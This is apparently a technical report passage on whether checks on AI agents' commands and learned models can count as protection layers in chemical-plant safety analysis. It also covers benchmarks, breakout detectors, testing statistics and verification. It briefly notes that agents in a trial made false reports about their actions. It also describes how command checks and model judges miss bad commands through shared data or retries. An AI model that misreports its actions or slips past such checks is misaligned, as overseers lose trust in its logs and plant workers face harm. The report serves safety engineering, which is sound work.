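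This difficulty is older than AI. Brazendale (1995) warned that computer-based systems had too many failure modes to predict or test completely, and gave the example of a computer opening a valve at the wrong time. But a conventional control program only carries out sequences that somebody wrote, so a hazard study can examine them, whereas an agent puts together new sequences as it runs.

One reply is to use a different kind of hazard study, such as System Theoretic Process Analysis, which starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For each control action, the analysts ask in which circumstances it would be dangerous for the controller to take it, fail to take it or take it at the wrong time. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to three AI systems, including a reinforcement-learning controller that sets insulin doses without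 a person approving them. They found that its main steps still worked but needed adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. The method would probably lead a team to ask when raising the reactor's setpoint is dangerous. But the team still has to think of the relevant circumstances, and the method doesn't provide the frequency that a layer of protection analysis needs.

It is better to organise the study by the physical state of the plant. The agent can make an enormous number of moves, but far fewer physical conditions can burst the vessel, and one of them is a build-up of unreacted liquid. A separate safety function could stop the feed whenever the reactor is too cold for the liquids to react promptly, which would prevent the build-up regardless of which moves had cooled the reactor. This fits Koelemij's view that the origin of a disturbance matters less than whether it can push the process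 outside its safe limits. This approach depends on engineers knowing the dangerous states and being able to measure them, which is easier for a well-studied reaction than for a whole refinery.

### Difficulties raised by an IEC committee secretary

Rudy Belliardi is secretary of IEC TC 65, the committee for industrial measurement, control and automation, which oversees the group that maintains IEC 61511. In a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026, he listed the difficulties that machine learning and autonomous agents create for safety and security. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) gives his personal opinion, not the committee's. The table lists the main difficulties with possible responses. Belliardi's own suggestions include logging, standard tests and fail-safe operation.

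| Difficulty | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Agents can change roles | Fix what the agent can reach through access rights that it can't alter |
| Probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify | Count demands and assume a pessimistic rate |
| Incidents may not be reproducible | Record the inputs, commands and model version |
| Auditing may not be possible | Log decisions and document the reasons for them |
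| Engineers may have to retrain a model instead of patching one part | Treat each retrained model as a new version and test it again |
| Testing is in its infancy | Develop standard forms of test |
| Availability is hard to assess | Design the system to fail safe and restart |

Random outputs alone need not undermine the calculation. If an agent had a fixed chance of error in each situation, and the mix of situations stayed the same, its errors would occur at a steady average rate that analysts could use like any other failure rate. Changes to the model or the plant are a bigger problem because they alter that rate. Randomness does make incidents harder to investigate, because engineers may rerun the same inputs and see the agent respond correctly. The shutdown can still stop a runaway that engineers cannot reproduce, but they may not know how to prevent the next one.

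The agents in the dry-room trial made false reports, so an agent's logged reasons for its actions deserve less trust than its logged commands. A program separate from the agent should keep the log, and investigators should check the agent's explanation before relying on it.

The AI's availability matters because the reactor still needs cooling when the AI stops. An ordinary control loop could take over, but the handover may fail, for instance if the loop starts from an outdated setpoint. If the computer running the agent stopped ten times a year and one handover in ten failed, the reactor would lose cooling once a year. That would raise the burst frequency to ten times the target even if the agent never made a bad decision.

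## Can a check on the AI's commands count as a protection layer?

A command check can reduce the demands that an AI places on the outer layers. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers can also credit it with a risk reduction factor of up to 10, but only against bad commands and only if it shares very little with the AI that issues them. More often, the check makes the initiating event less frequent, which belongs in a different part of the calculation.

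### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares each command with fixed numbers, as in Joo and Kim's dry-room trial. A check like this needs no model of the plant, so engineers can test every rule before they connect the AI.

Fixed limits do not change with the plant's condition. Raising the reactor's temperature setpoint is harmless on most days but dangerous after unreacted liquid has built up, and a range check gives the same result in both cases. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature setpoint that is within its range but unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open.

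### Switching to a simple controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. Simplex pairs a complex controller with a simple backup. The backup may run the plant inefficiently, but engineers know the states from which it can restore safe operation. A monitor lets the complex controller act while the plant is well inside those states, and switches to the backup before the plant leaves them.

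Suppose that closing the feed and opening the cooling fully will bring the reactor down from any temperature below 90 °C. The AI normally runs the cooling, and the simple controller can do only this. If the temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute, the monitor reads it once a minute and the valves take two minutes to move, the reactor can warm by 6 °C before the cooling is fully open. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller at 84 °C or lower.

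Nobody has to understand the AI for this to work. But the simple controller still needs a working valve and a correct temperature reading, and it can't help if the cooling water supply has failed.

### Staying inside a safe set

Shielding tests each command against a set of safe states that engineers compute beforehand from a model of the plant. They first mark the states in which the vessel bursts. Then they mark every state from which a disturbance could push the plant into a marked state despite the controller's best response, and repeat this step until they find no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set. The shield permits a command only if the plant would remain in that set under every disturbance in the model. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018.

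If the model included the amount of unreacted liquid, a shield would block further feed to a cold reactor that a range check would allow, but it would probably have to estimate that amount from the feed flow and temperature. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables, since five variables divided into 100 steps each give ten billion states.

A control barrier function avoids listing the states. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The check permits a command only if

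dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h is large and the plant may move towards the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the plant may not move any further out. If a command breaks the inequality, the check typically replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

For the reactor, let h = 90 − T, where T is the temperature in °C. The inequality limits the rate of temperature rise to α(90 − T). If α is 0.1 per minute, the limit is 3 °C a minute at 60 °C, 1 °C a minute at 80 °C and zero at 90 °C. If the reaction heats the contents by 2 °C a minute, the cooling must offset at least 1 °C a minute at 80 °C and 2 °C a minute at 90 °C. The check raises any weaker cooling command to that level.

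The guarantee depends on the cooling capacity and the accuracy of the check's data. If the cooling can remove only 1.5 °C a minute, no command satisfies the inequality at 90 °C, so the engineers must choose a smaller safe set. If the reaction heats the reactor by 3 °C a minute but the check assumes 2 °C, an AI that always commands too little cooling can bring the reactor to 100 °C. A thermometer that reads 10 °C low has the same effect.

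### Simulating the proposed move

A simulation check copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the proposed command and runs the model forward. It can catch commands whose harm depends on how the plant responds over time.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared this with other checks on a simulated plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. The plant has 11 separate safety functions that the agent cannot change. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Agents with checks reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8 when they used GPT-5 nano or one of two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B.

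The type of check made a large difference to the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Check on Llama 3.2 3B | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only whether the command is valid and within range | 13 |
| Fixed rules on the evidence, authority and procedure behind the command | 7 |
| A second call to the same model, acting as judge | 15 |

A judge that uses the same model may make the same mistake as the agent it is judging.

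The simulation check started from an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state, which would not be available in a real plant. In one fault, the reactor's pressure transmitter reads 1.2 bar too low. A controller that holds the reading at the normal 3.0 bar will drive the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the first safety function acts. The benchmark's check used the true pressure, but a check connected to the same transmitter in a real plant would use the false reading of 3.0 bar. Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the agent decided, so their results don't show whether it would have acted in time.

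### The distillation benchmark

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, measured the effects of an AI supervisor and its check separately. The July 2026 study uses a standard simulated column that separates two liquids. The target is 99 per cent of the lighter liquid at the top and 1 per cent at the bottom. Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

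1. ordinary control loops
2. a conventional controller that uses a linear model of the column
3. the same conventional controller, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash setting its purity targets every five minutes
4. the third arrangement with a simulation check on every target

The score adds up the purity error over an hour, so lower is better. The main comparison covered 16 unusual combinations of feed flow and composition, with ten repeats of each. Rosenthal set two thresholds before obtaining any results from the language model. The supervisor would count as strong if the ratio of its error to the conventional controller's was at most 0.50, and as failing if the ratio was above 0.67. The verdict used the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio.

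| Task | Error of conventional controller | Error with language model, no check | Upper end of ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target from an unusual starting point | 162.08 | 58.55 | 0.36 | Strong |
| Hold the target when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 | 16.0 | Fails |

The errors are 95th percentiles, so they describe the worse runs. The language model helped when the column started far from its target, where a linear model fits poorly. But about 416 of its 800 runs on that task failed, so the advantage may partly reflect which runs finished. The language model made the error about ten times larger when the column was already on target and only had to handle a change in the feed.

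It also did badly in a smaller test where it ran on top of the ordinary control loops. The median error was 1.8 to 8.2 times that of the loops alone across all four feed disturbances. A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, also handled disturbances worse than the conventional controller, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

The check simulated the column 30 minutes ahead and compared the forecast with nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the forecast broke a limit, the check replaced the new target with the last one it had accepted.

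The check could not detect the start of a slow drift. At one operating point, a 20 per cent rise in feed flow pushed the column off its target. In 6 of 10 runs without the check, the language model adopted the drifting purity as its new target, and did so again as the column drifted further. When the check was added, it still accepted the early targets, because the forecast held each one constant for 30 minutes and stayed within the limits. The forecast left out the later targets, which were the dangerous ones. The check eventually intervened and cut the median error from 6.4 to 0.49, but it could not bring the column back to specification because the last accepted target had also drifted.

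A limit on total change, like the one in the dry room, might have stopped this earlier. Rosenthal found that adding one instruction to the language model's prompt prevented the drift in all ten runs.

Many of the refusals had little to do with danger. Rosenthal had predicted almost none at the normal operating point, but the check refused 110 of 120 proposals in three of the five scenarios there. The 99 per cent purity target was exactly on one of the nine limits, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. This accounted for 534 of the 590 refusals in the main test of the check. In 221 cases, the check replaced a target with the identical target. At one operating point, it ended all 50 runs at the first proposal. The check was also useful in 318 refusals, where it replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target.

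The check's formal detection rate was 100 per cent, but only because its own forecast defined what counted as a violation. The forecast also used an exact copy of the column. The benchmark therefore gives no probability of failure on demand that an analyst could use for a real check.

### A fixed order of priority

In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own language-model agent and settle conflicts between agents by a fixed order of priority. They tested the design on dairy barn ventilation over a four-day scenario. The agents used a small Qwen model on a single consumer graphics card and acted every five minutes.

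Skogestad (2026) explains the mechanism in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, using conventional controllers for a similar barn. A fan has to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a cold day, the temperature controller might calculate a fan speed of 20 per cent and the carbon dioxide controller 60 per cent. A selector passes on the higher value. Because this selector is the last one before the fan, air quality takes priority and the barn may cool below 5 °C.

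The rule enforces this order whatever the agents request, but it doesn't detect a wrong request. If the carbon dioxide agent mistakenly requested 10 per cent, the fan would run at 20 per cent and the air would get worse, even though the selector had worked as designed. A simulation check could catch this mistake, but unlike the selector, it would need a model of the barn.

In the reactor, a selector could send the cooling valve the larger of two commands, one from the AI and one from a simple temperature controller. The AI could then add cooling but never reduce it below the simple controller's command. This would block the most direct route to a runaway, but the AI could still overcool the reactor and let unreacted liquid build up.

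### A sputtering machine and an X-ray facility

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote and ran recipes on a sputtering machine, which deposits thin layers of material in a vacuum. The machine's control software checked each command against the agent's permissions, validated its recipes and applied the same interlocks as for human operators.

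These checks permitted the agent's commands in three cases that went wrong. The machine ran a complete recipe with no sample in the holder, because it has no sensor to detect one. A base layer came out at about 13 nanometres instead of 19.7, because a deposition rate measured on thin layers did not hold for a thick one. A recipe that passed validation without warnings produced mirrors whose repeating layers were 20 per cent too thick. People found all three problems by examining or measuring the samples.

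Two other faults would matter more in a chemical plant. Before the runs, a researcher noticed that the argon and nitrogen valve labels were swapped in the machine's configuration file. A recipe that was correct according to the file could therefore supply the wrong gas, and the safety software could not detect this. In the first run, the power supplies delivered no voltage while the software returned old readings, so the agent could not tell that there was no plasma. A check that uses the same file or readings as the AI misses the same faults.

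The machine also did not close any valves or stop any gas when a recipe paused on a fault, because its configuration did not define a safe holding state. A successful reply to a command meant only that the software had accepted the command. After an abort command, the shutdown took about 30 seconds. A check that orders a safe response therefore has to confirm that the equipment has carried it out. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. Nobody deliberately tried to defeat the software's checks.

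Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw recommendations from the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois. They treat an agent as a fallible operator and place physical limits in firmware or the control system where possible, since a model may misread limits in its instructions. They also suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway gives the agent read-only access to selected signals, and it allows writes only to the channels the agent's task requires. Changing the agent's code cannot remove these restrictions.

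Du and colleagues also recommend a lock that applies to every program able to command an instrument. A check inside the agent's own software does not stop a second program from moving the same motor. These are design recommendations without failure rates to support a numerical credit.

In a layer of protection analysis, a gateway mainly removes causes. If the reactor's agent cannot write to the feed valve, the analyst can delete the scenarios in which the agent opens it. The analyst should not then also credit the gateway as a layer in those scenarios.

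### When the check earns nothing

A command check is not a protection layer in a scenario caused by something other than a command. If the reactor's cooling pump stops or its cooling valve sticks, there is no unsafe command for the check to refuse. The check also gets no credit if the same fault makes both it and the AI fail.

| Shared with the AI | Example of a fault | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
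| Temperature transmitter | Reads 10 °C low | Approves too little cooling |
| Plant model | Understates the heat of reaction | Approves too little cooling |
| Computer | Freezes with the cooling valve nearly closed | Stops working |
| Network | Loses its connection to the valve | Cannot send a safe command |

A shared transmitter is the easiest of these to handle, because its failure rate is known and the analyst can treat it as a separate cause. If it has one dangerous fault per 100 years, and the alarm, shutdown and relief device work as before, it adds only 0.2 bursts per million years.

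The risk is harder to assess when the controller and the check share a plant model, because nobody has a failure rate for errors that affect both. The learned controller at Yokkaichi was trained on a simulator. If a plant used the same simulator to check such a controller's commands, an error in the simulator could both produce a bad command and cause the check to approve it.

Suppose a fraction s of the AI's dangerous commands come from something it shares with the check, and the check misses a fraction p of the rest. Its probability of failure on demand is then

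PFD = s + (1 − s)p

If p is 0.05, the check has a failure probability of 0.1 or less only if s is at most about 0.053, or one dangerous command in 19. If s is 0.3, the failure probability is 0.335 and the risk reduction factor is only 3. Better rules would lower p but not help with the shared faults.

### When it can earn a factor of up to 10

A check can earn a factor of 10 against the AI's bad commands under the following conditions:

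- It has its own sensors and processor, and does not rely on the AI's plant model.
- The AI has no route to the equipment that avoids the check.
- It can bring the reactor to a safe state. Refusing a command is not enough if the last accepted command has become dangerous.
- The plant regularly tests it with dangerous commands and controls changes to its rules.

To claim more than 10, engineers would have to build the check to the standard for safety systems.

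The agent in the previous section loses control of the cooling once a year. Suppose its own commands cause 0.9 of these losses a year and equipment failures cause the other 0.1. A check that cuts the losses caused by commands by a factor of 10 reduces the total to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 a year. The vessel then bursts 3.8 times in a million years instead of 20, which is still above the target of 2. To meet the target, the shutdown needs a failure probability of about 0.0105 (SIL 1), compared with 0.002 (SIL 2) without the check.

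This result depends on where the check runs. The reactor's alarm runs in the basic process control system. If the check runs there too, and the analyst treats the AI as part of that system, only one of the two can be credited, because the system can receive only one credit. Crediting the check instead of the alarm leaves the burst frequency at 20 in a million years. The case for crediting both is stronger if the AI runs on a separate computer and cannot change the control system's programs. The check's safe response also needs its own final device, because if it closes the same feed valve as the shutdown, a stuck valve defeats both.

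Retries also weaken the claim. Vyas and Mercangöz allow up to four proposals for each decision. If all four were dangerous and the check independently missed each with a probability of 0.1, at least one would get through 34 per cent of the time. Telling the model why a proposal was rejected can help it correct the mistake, but can also lead it to a version of the same mistake that the check does not recognise. If a plant needs a risk reduction factor of 10, it should therefore hand over to the fallback after the first dangerous proposal.

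### When it lowers the demand rate

A check that doesn't qualify as a layer can still prevent many accidents. The analyst can treat the AI and its check as one controller and use the rate at which the pair loses control of the cooling as the frequency of the initiating event. The check then receives no further credit. Unless the company builds the pair to the standard, the analyst cannot claim a rate below about 0.1 failures a year, however good the check is.

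In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, plant stops fell from 18 to between 5 and 8. This is a benefit of this kind, since the agent and its check left fewer faults for the safety functions to deal with. But all 20 scenarios began with a fault, so the tests do not show how many new demands the agent would create during normal operation.

The analyst must not count this benefit twice. Suppose that during a trial, the AI and its check together lose cooling 0.5 times a year. If the analyst enters 0.5 as the frequency of the cause and then multiplies by 0.1 for the check, the analysis predicts one burst per million years, which is half the target. The correct figure is 10 bursts per million years, or five times the target, because the check was already stopping the commands it could recognise during the trial, and the 0.5 counts only the losses that remained.

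To credit the check as a protection layer, the analyst has to start from the rate of dangerous commands before the check acts. The check's log records the refused commands, but many of them may be harmless, as the dry-room trial and the distillation benchmark showed. Counting every refusal as a prevented loss of cooling would exaggerate the check's effect, so someone has to judge what each refused command would have done to the reactor. If no one can do this reliably, the analyst should use the measured rate for the AI and its check together.

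## Can a learned model itself be a protection layer?

A learned model can detect some hazards that a fixed limit misses, and manufacturers have sold flame detectors containing learned models since 2006. Crediting such a model in a layer of protection analysis requires knowing how often it would miss a real demand. A hazard as rare as the reactor's runaway will not cause enough real demands at any plant to measure that rate.

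### Hazards without a simple threshold

The feed shutdown's high-temperature limit does not detect unreacted liquid building up in a cold reactor. A learned model could estimate the amount of unreacted liquid from the feed flow, the temperatures and the heat the cooling water removes, and stop the feed while that amount is still small.

*Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) describes alarms for simulated reactors in which a model uses several measurements together to estimate the probability that the process will go on to an unsafe state instead of returning to normal. Plants usually take their alarm limits from hazard studies, which cover only the events that somebody thought of. The researchers instead trained the model on rare excursions that a sampling method generated from random disturbances, so nobody had to list the causes in advance.

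Fire is a hazard of this kind because welding and hot machinery also give off infrared light. General Monitors' *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2017) describes a detector in which several sensors measure different wavelengths and a neural network decides whether the source is a flame. New Equipment Digest's *Innovative Multi-Spectral IR Flame Detector With Neural Network Technology* (2006) announced the first version. The maker describes the current version as "SIL 3 Suitable" and certified to IEC 61508, so a learned model can be part of certified safety equipment.

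That rating does not measure how likely the network is to mistake a real fire for welding. The detector checks its window and circuits every two minutes, which can reveal a dirty window but not a kind of fire that the network fails to recognise. Engineers can look for such gaps by lighting hundreds of test fires, but they can't set off hundreds of runaway reactions in a full-size reactor.

### Tears in the steel shell

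Steel casting provides field results. Molten steel flows through a water-cooled copper mould and leaves it as a slab with a solid shell and a liquid core. Sometimes the shell sticks to the mould (a "sticker") and tears. If the tear leaves the mould before it heals, liquid steel pours out (a "breakout"). Slowing the casting gives the shell time to heal. A sticker produces a characteristic temperature pattern that spreads from one thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) to its neighbours, so no single temperature reveals it.

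In *Mold breakout prediction in slab continuous casting*, He and Zhang (2018) combined a small neural network with fixed rules at a Chinese steel plant whose moulds have 168 thermocouples. The network takes the last 30 seconds of readings from one thermocouple and outputs a value near 1 if they resemble a sticker. The rules then count how many thermocouples in two neighbouring rows show the pattern, and raise an alarm when the count reaches six. He and Zhang compared this system with the plant's existing rules-only system over two months and 2,930 heats (batches of steel).

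| | Network with rules | Existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers detected | 19 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| False alarms | 4 | 65 |

The reduction in false alarms is convincing, and it matters for safety because staff are more likely to bypass a system that often stops production unnecessarily. The evidence on missed stickers is much weaker. A detector that catches 19 out of 19 could still have a miss probability as high as 0.146, at 95 per cent confidence, which is a risk reduction factor of only about 7. The two systems disagreed about two stickers, and if they were equally good, the network would be right about both by chance a quarter of the time. The network also seems to have had no control over the casting, because both stickers that the existing system missed ended in breakouts. The trial therefore tested detection but not the response, which a complete layer must include.

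SIENA's *Alarm Identification with SENECA*, a case study from a European programme on neural networks, describes a similar network that ran beside a conventional algorithm for several months. Both detected every real case, but the network did so up to 14 seconds earlier. This is useful on a caster, where the time to act may be only tens of seconds.

It isn't clear that such results require a learned model. *Productivity Enhancement by Prediction of Liquid Steel Breakout during Continuous Casting Process* reports that a network at India's Bokaro steel plant caught all 13 breakouts in a trial from April to September 2021, with six false alarms. *An Intelligent Logic-Based Mold Breakout Prediction System Algorithm* reports that written rules also caught all 13 at the same plant in the same months, with three false alarms. These figures need caution because the network study dates seven of its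 13 breakouts to October and November, after the trial ended.

### How many test demands credit requires

The formula λT/2 covers random hardware faults but not a trained model's misses, which are systematic. The model's probability of failure on demand is the share of real demands it would miss, so this probability depends on the plant as well as the model.

Testing can put an upper limit on that share. If the model misses a fraction p of demands, it passes n independent, realistic tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure probability of at most p with 95 per cent confidence, the plant needs enough tests to bring this down to 0.05:

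n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The table applies the formula to the reactor. The last column assumes that the model runs without controlling the feed valve and that every loss of cooling (0.1 per year) counts as a test.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss | Years at one reactor with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 236 | 1,490 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
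| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29,950 |

The feed shutdown needs a failure probability of 0.02, including its sensors and valve. If the sensors and valve account for 0.01, the model needs 299 tests instead of 149. The 299 tests would take 30 years even with 100 identical reactors.

Researchers often set lower goals for learned detectors. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (2026), which covers batteries that overheat uncontrollably, sets a goal of a detection rate above 85 per cent and false alarms in fewer than 10 per cent of test experiments. A feed shutdown that missed 15 per cent of demands would let the reactor burst 15 times in a million years, seven and a half times the target rate.

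### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that some software needs, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for an airliner. They calculated that an assessor who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. To justify the same 50% estimate for a billion hours, the assessor would need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

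A developer's good record adds little. If a method has produced n successful products and no failures, and the assessor again starts without an opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. Even this assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

The reactor's requirement is far less demanding, and Littlewood and Strigini's argument does not rule it out. They later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 0.0001. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Engineers could easily run 149 tests if they could produce realistic runaways at will.

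Later work has tried to get more from limited evidence with the worst-case Bayesian methods that Salako and Muhammad extended. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, uses a more general calculation that allows for failures, because earlier versions assumed a record without failures and AI systems do fail in operation. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), other researchers have done preliminary work on binary classifiers, models that choose between two answers such as "trip" and "do not trip". These methods let an assessor combine tests with other evidence, but they can't replace tests of kinds of upset that nobody has recorded.

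### Why the tests must resemble real demands

The figure of 149 tests holds only if they have the same mix of causes as real demands. Suppose engineers test the model on 149 different failures of the cooling valve and it detects them all. If contaminated feed causes a tenth of real runaways and the model misses every one of those, its true failure probability is at least 0.1. The reactor would then burst at least ten times per million years, which is at least five times the target rate.

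An ordinary proof test doesn't help much. If a technician heats one thermometer, a model that reads ten instruments receives one high temperature and nine normal readings, a combination that may never occur in a runaway. Technicians could instead feed recorded signals into all ten inputs, but if the model always responds to the same signals in the same way, playing one recording 149 times counts as only one test.

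Stickers are common enough on casters that a detector can be tested on real ones. At the rate in He and Zhang's trial, collecting 149 would take about 16 months. But that rate also places about 114 demands a year on the detector, so one with a miss probability of 0.02 would miss more than two stickers a year. At that demand rate, the standard would rate the function by failures per hour. When a hazard is frequent enough to test a detector properly, the detector also needs a lower miss probability.

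### What simulation can replace

Most researchers make up for missing upsets with artificial ones. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) calls the shortage of real failure data a major challenge in chemical process safety and uses a simulator of ethylene oxidation instead. *Deep Learning Methods for Detecting Thermal Runaway Events in Battery Production Lines* (2025) tested image-recognition models on heat events staged on a real production line, but the researchers ran out of time and staff before they could connect the models to the line. In *The Use of Deep Learning for Sticker Detection During Continuous Casting*, engineers had 11 real stickers for training and generated 6,307 more by shifting and mirroring them. The system caught all three real stickers in the test set, but with so few, the probability of missing one could still be as high as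 0.63 at 95 per cent confidence.

Simulating thousands of variations on known faults is an easy way to find demands that a model misses, and one miss may be enough to reject the model. A simulator can also show whether a trip would come early enough for the valve to close. Passing the simulated tests is harder to interpret, because real instruments may fail in ways the simulator leaves out. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought confidence would then depend on whether the test software was trustworthy, including the part that checks whether each response was correct.

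Their 1993 paper suggests allowing for this doubt by treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption behind the evidence is false. The result has the same form as the bound for software updates, ap + (1 − a). Here a is the probability that the simulation represents real demands well enough, and p is the failure probability that the simulated tests support.

With 2,995 successes, p is 0.001. If the engineers are 95 per cent sure of the simulator, the bound is 0.051, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.05. To support the reactor's figure of 0.02, they would have to be at least 98.1 per cent sure. They should be much less sure if they also trained the model on that simulator.

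Simulated tests also tend to resemble each other. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims. The 6,307 artificial stickers are an extreme example, since they all came from 11 events.

### Narrowing what the model has to do

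Freezing the model, so that it stops learning once in use, keeps the test results relevant. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), engineers can't trace the effects of retraining in enough detail to recheck only part of the system. Freezing doesn't correct mistakes the model has already learned, and the plant around it continues to change.

Engineers can also credit the model only within a stated range of inputs and shut off the feed when an input leaves that range. Checking each instrument against its range is easy, but the model may still receive unfamiliar combinations of readings. Five inputs divided into ten bands each give 100,000 combinations, and the records of a well-run plant will cover few of them.

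A second program could detect such combinations by measuring how far the current readings are from the training data, and trip the plant when the distance is too large. This program would need its own evidence of reliability. If a fifth of real demands were unfamiliar and the program missed a tenth of those, up to 2 per cent of all demands could get past both programs, which would use up the shutdown's whole allowance of 0.02. Setting the program to react sooner would cause more false trips. The program also can't detect a fault that makes the readings look normal, such as a stuck thermometer.

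Another option is to train a model that people can read. The ethylene study used a method that produces logical rules instead of a network. Engineers can review a rule such as "trip if the pressure falls while the feed rises" as they would any other program. They may find a wrong rule this way but could still overlook a missing one.

### A conventional trip in parallel

The safest arrangement keeps the conventional feed shutdown and lets the learned model trip the feed as well. The shutdown keeps its failure probability of 0.02 as long as the model cannot disable it, which Koelemij also requires. The model then needs no credit for reducing risk, though its early trips may still prevent accidents. The main drawback is additional false trips.

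Operators who claim credit for both a conventional trip and a learned model can't simply multiply the two failure probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one runaway in 20 is hard to detect because the heat builds up far from the instruments. The trip misses 30 per cent of these hard cases and 2 per cent of all runaways, while the model misses 90 per cent and 10 per cent. Both then miss about 1.4 per cent of all runaways, compared with the 0.2 per cent that multiplication would predict.

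*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method that avoids this problem for a complex channel paired with one so simple that it may have no design faults. The chance that design faults defeat both channels is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has a design fault. If the complex channel is a learned model that misses a tenth of demands, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the simple trip has no design faults, this upper limit is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Hardware failures, such as a stuck feed valve that both channels use, add to this figure.

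This method suits a model that duplicates a good temperature trip, but not one the plant installed to detect a hazard that temperature alone can't reveal. A temperature trip may work exactly as programmed and still miss the build-up of unreacted liquid, so engineers could not call it perfect for that scenario.

### Formal verification of small networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas testing can only sample that range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compared seven verification programs. The best one settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample (an input that violates the property) in 1,082.

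The competition's tasks show how a network's size limits what researchers try to prove about it. The programs did not solve every problem within the time limits.

| Network's purpose | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is correct over stated ranges |
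| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Includes stable estimates when 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40 per cent |
| Image recognition | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to a given picture do not change the answer |

He and Zhang's network is small enough for such methods, with 30 inputs and, judging by its layout, only 385 parameters. Engineers might prove that every temperature curve within 2 °C of a recorded sticker produces an output in the alarm range. The proof would not show that all future stickers will resemble the recorded ones.

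Littlewood and Strigini's two objections to relying on proofs still apply. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description rather than to the real product. The competition includes problems with known answers to catch faulty verification programs. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that gave different outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so a proof about a network may not hold exactly on the processor that a plant installs.

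A proof about the network alone also doesn't establish that the reactor stays safe, because that depends on how fast the temperature rises while the feed valve closes. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a related competition for programs that check a network together with a mathematical model of the system it controls. Four programs took part in 2026. Their proofs depend on that model just as simulated tests depend on a simulator.

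The main difficulty in verifying a learned protection layer is specifying what to prove. To prove that a network trips in every dangerous state, engineers need an exact description of those states in terms of the available measurements. If they have one, they can usually program the trip directly, without a learned model. Otherwise, they can still prove narrower properties, for example that a higher temperature never cancels a trip. That proof would rule out one kind of erratic behaviour, but engineers would still need test demands to estimate how many runaways the model misses.

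## How can AI make several layers fail together?

One AI fault can defeat several layers if they rely on the same data, model or advice, even when they have separate sensors, processors and valves. In the reactor example, the damage depends on which layers fail together with the cooling control.

| Layers that fail with the cooling control | Bursts per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Alarm response | 20 |
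| Alarm response and feed shutdown | 1,000 |
| Alarm response, feed shutdown and relief device | 100,000 |

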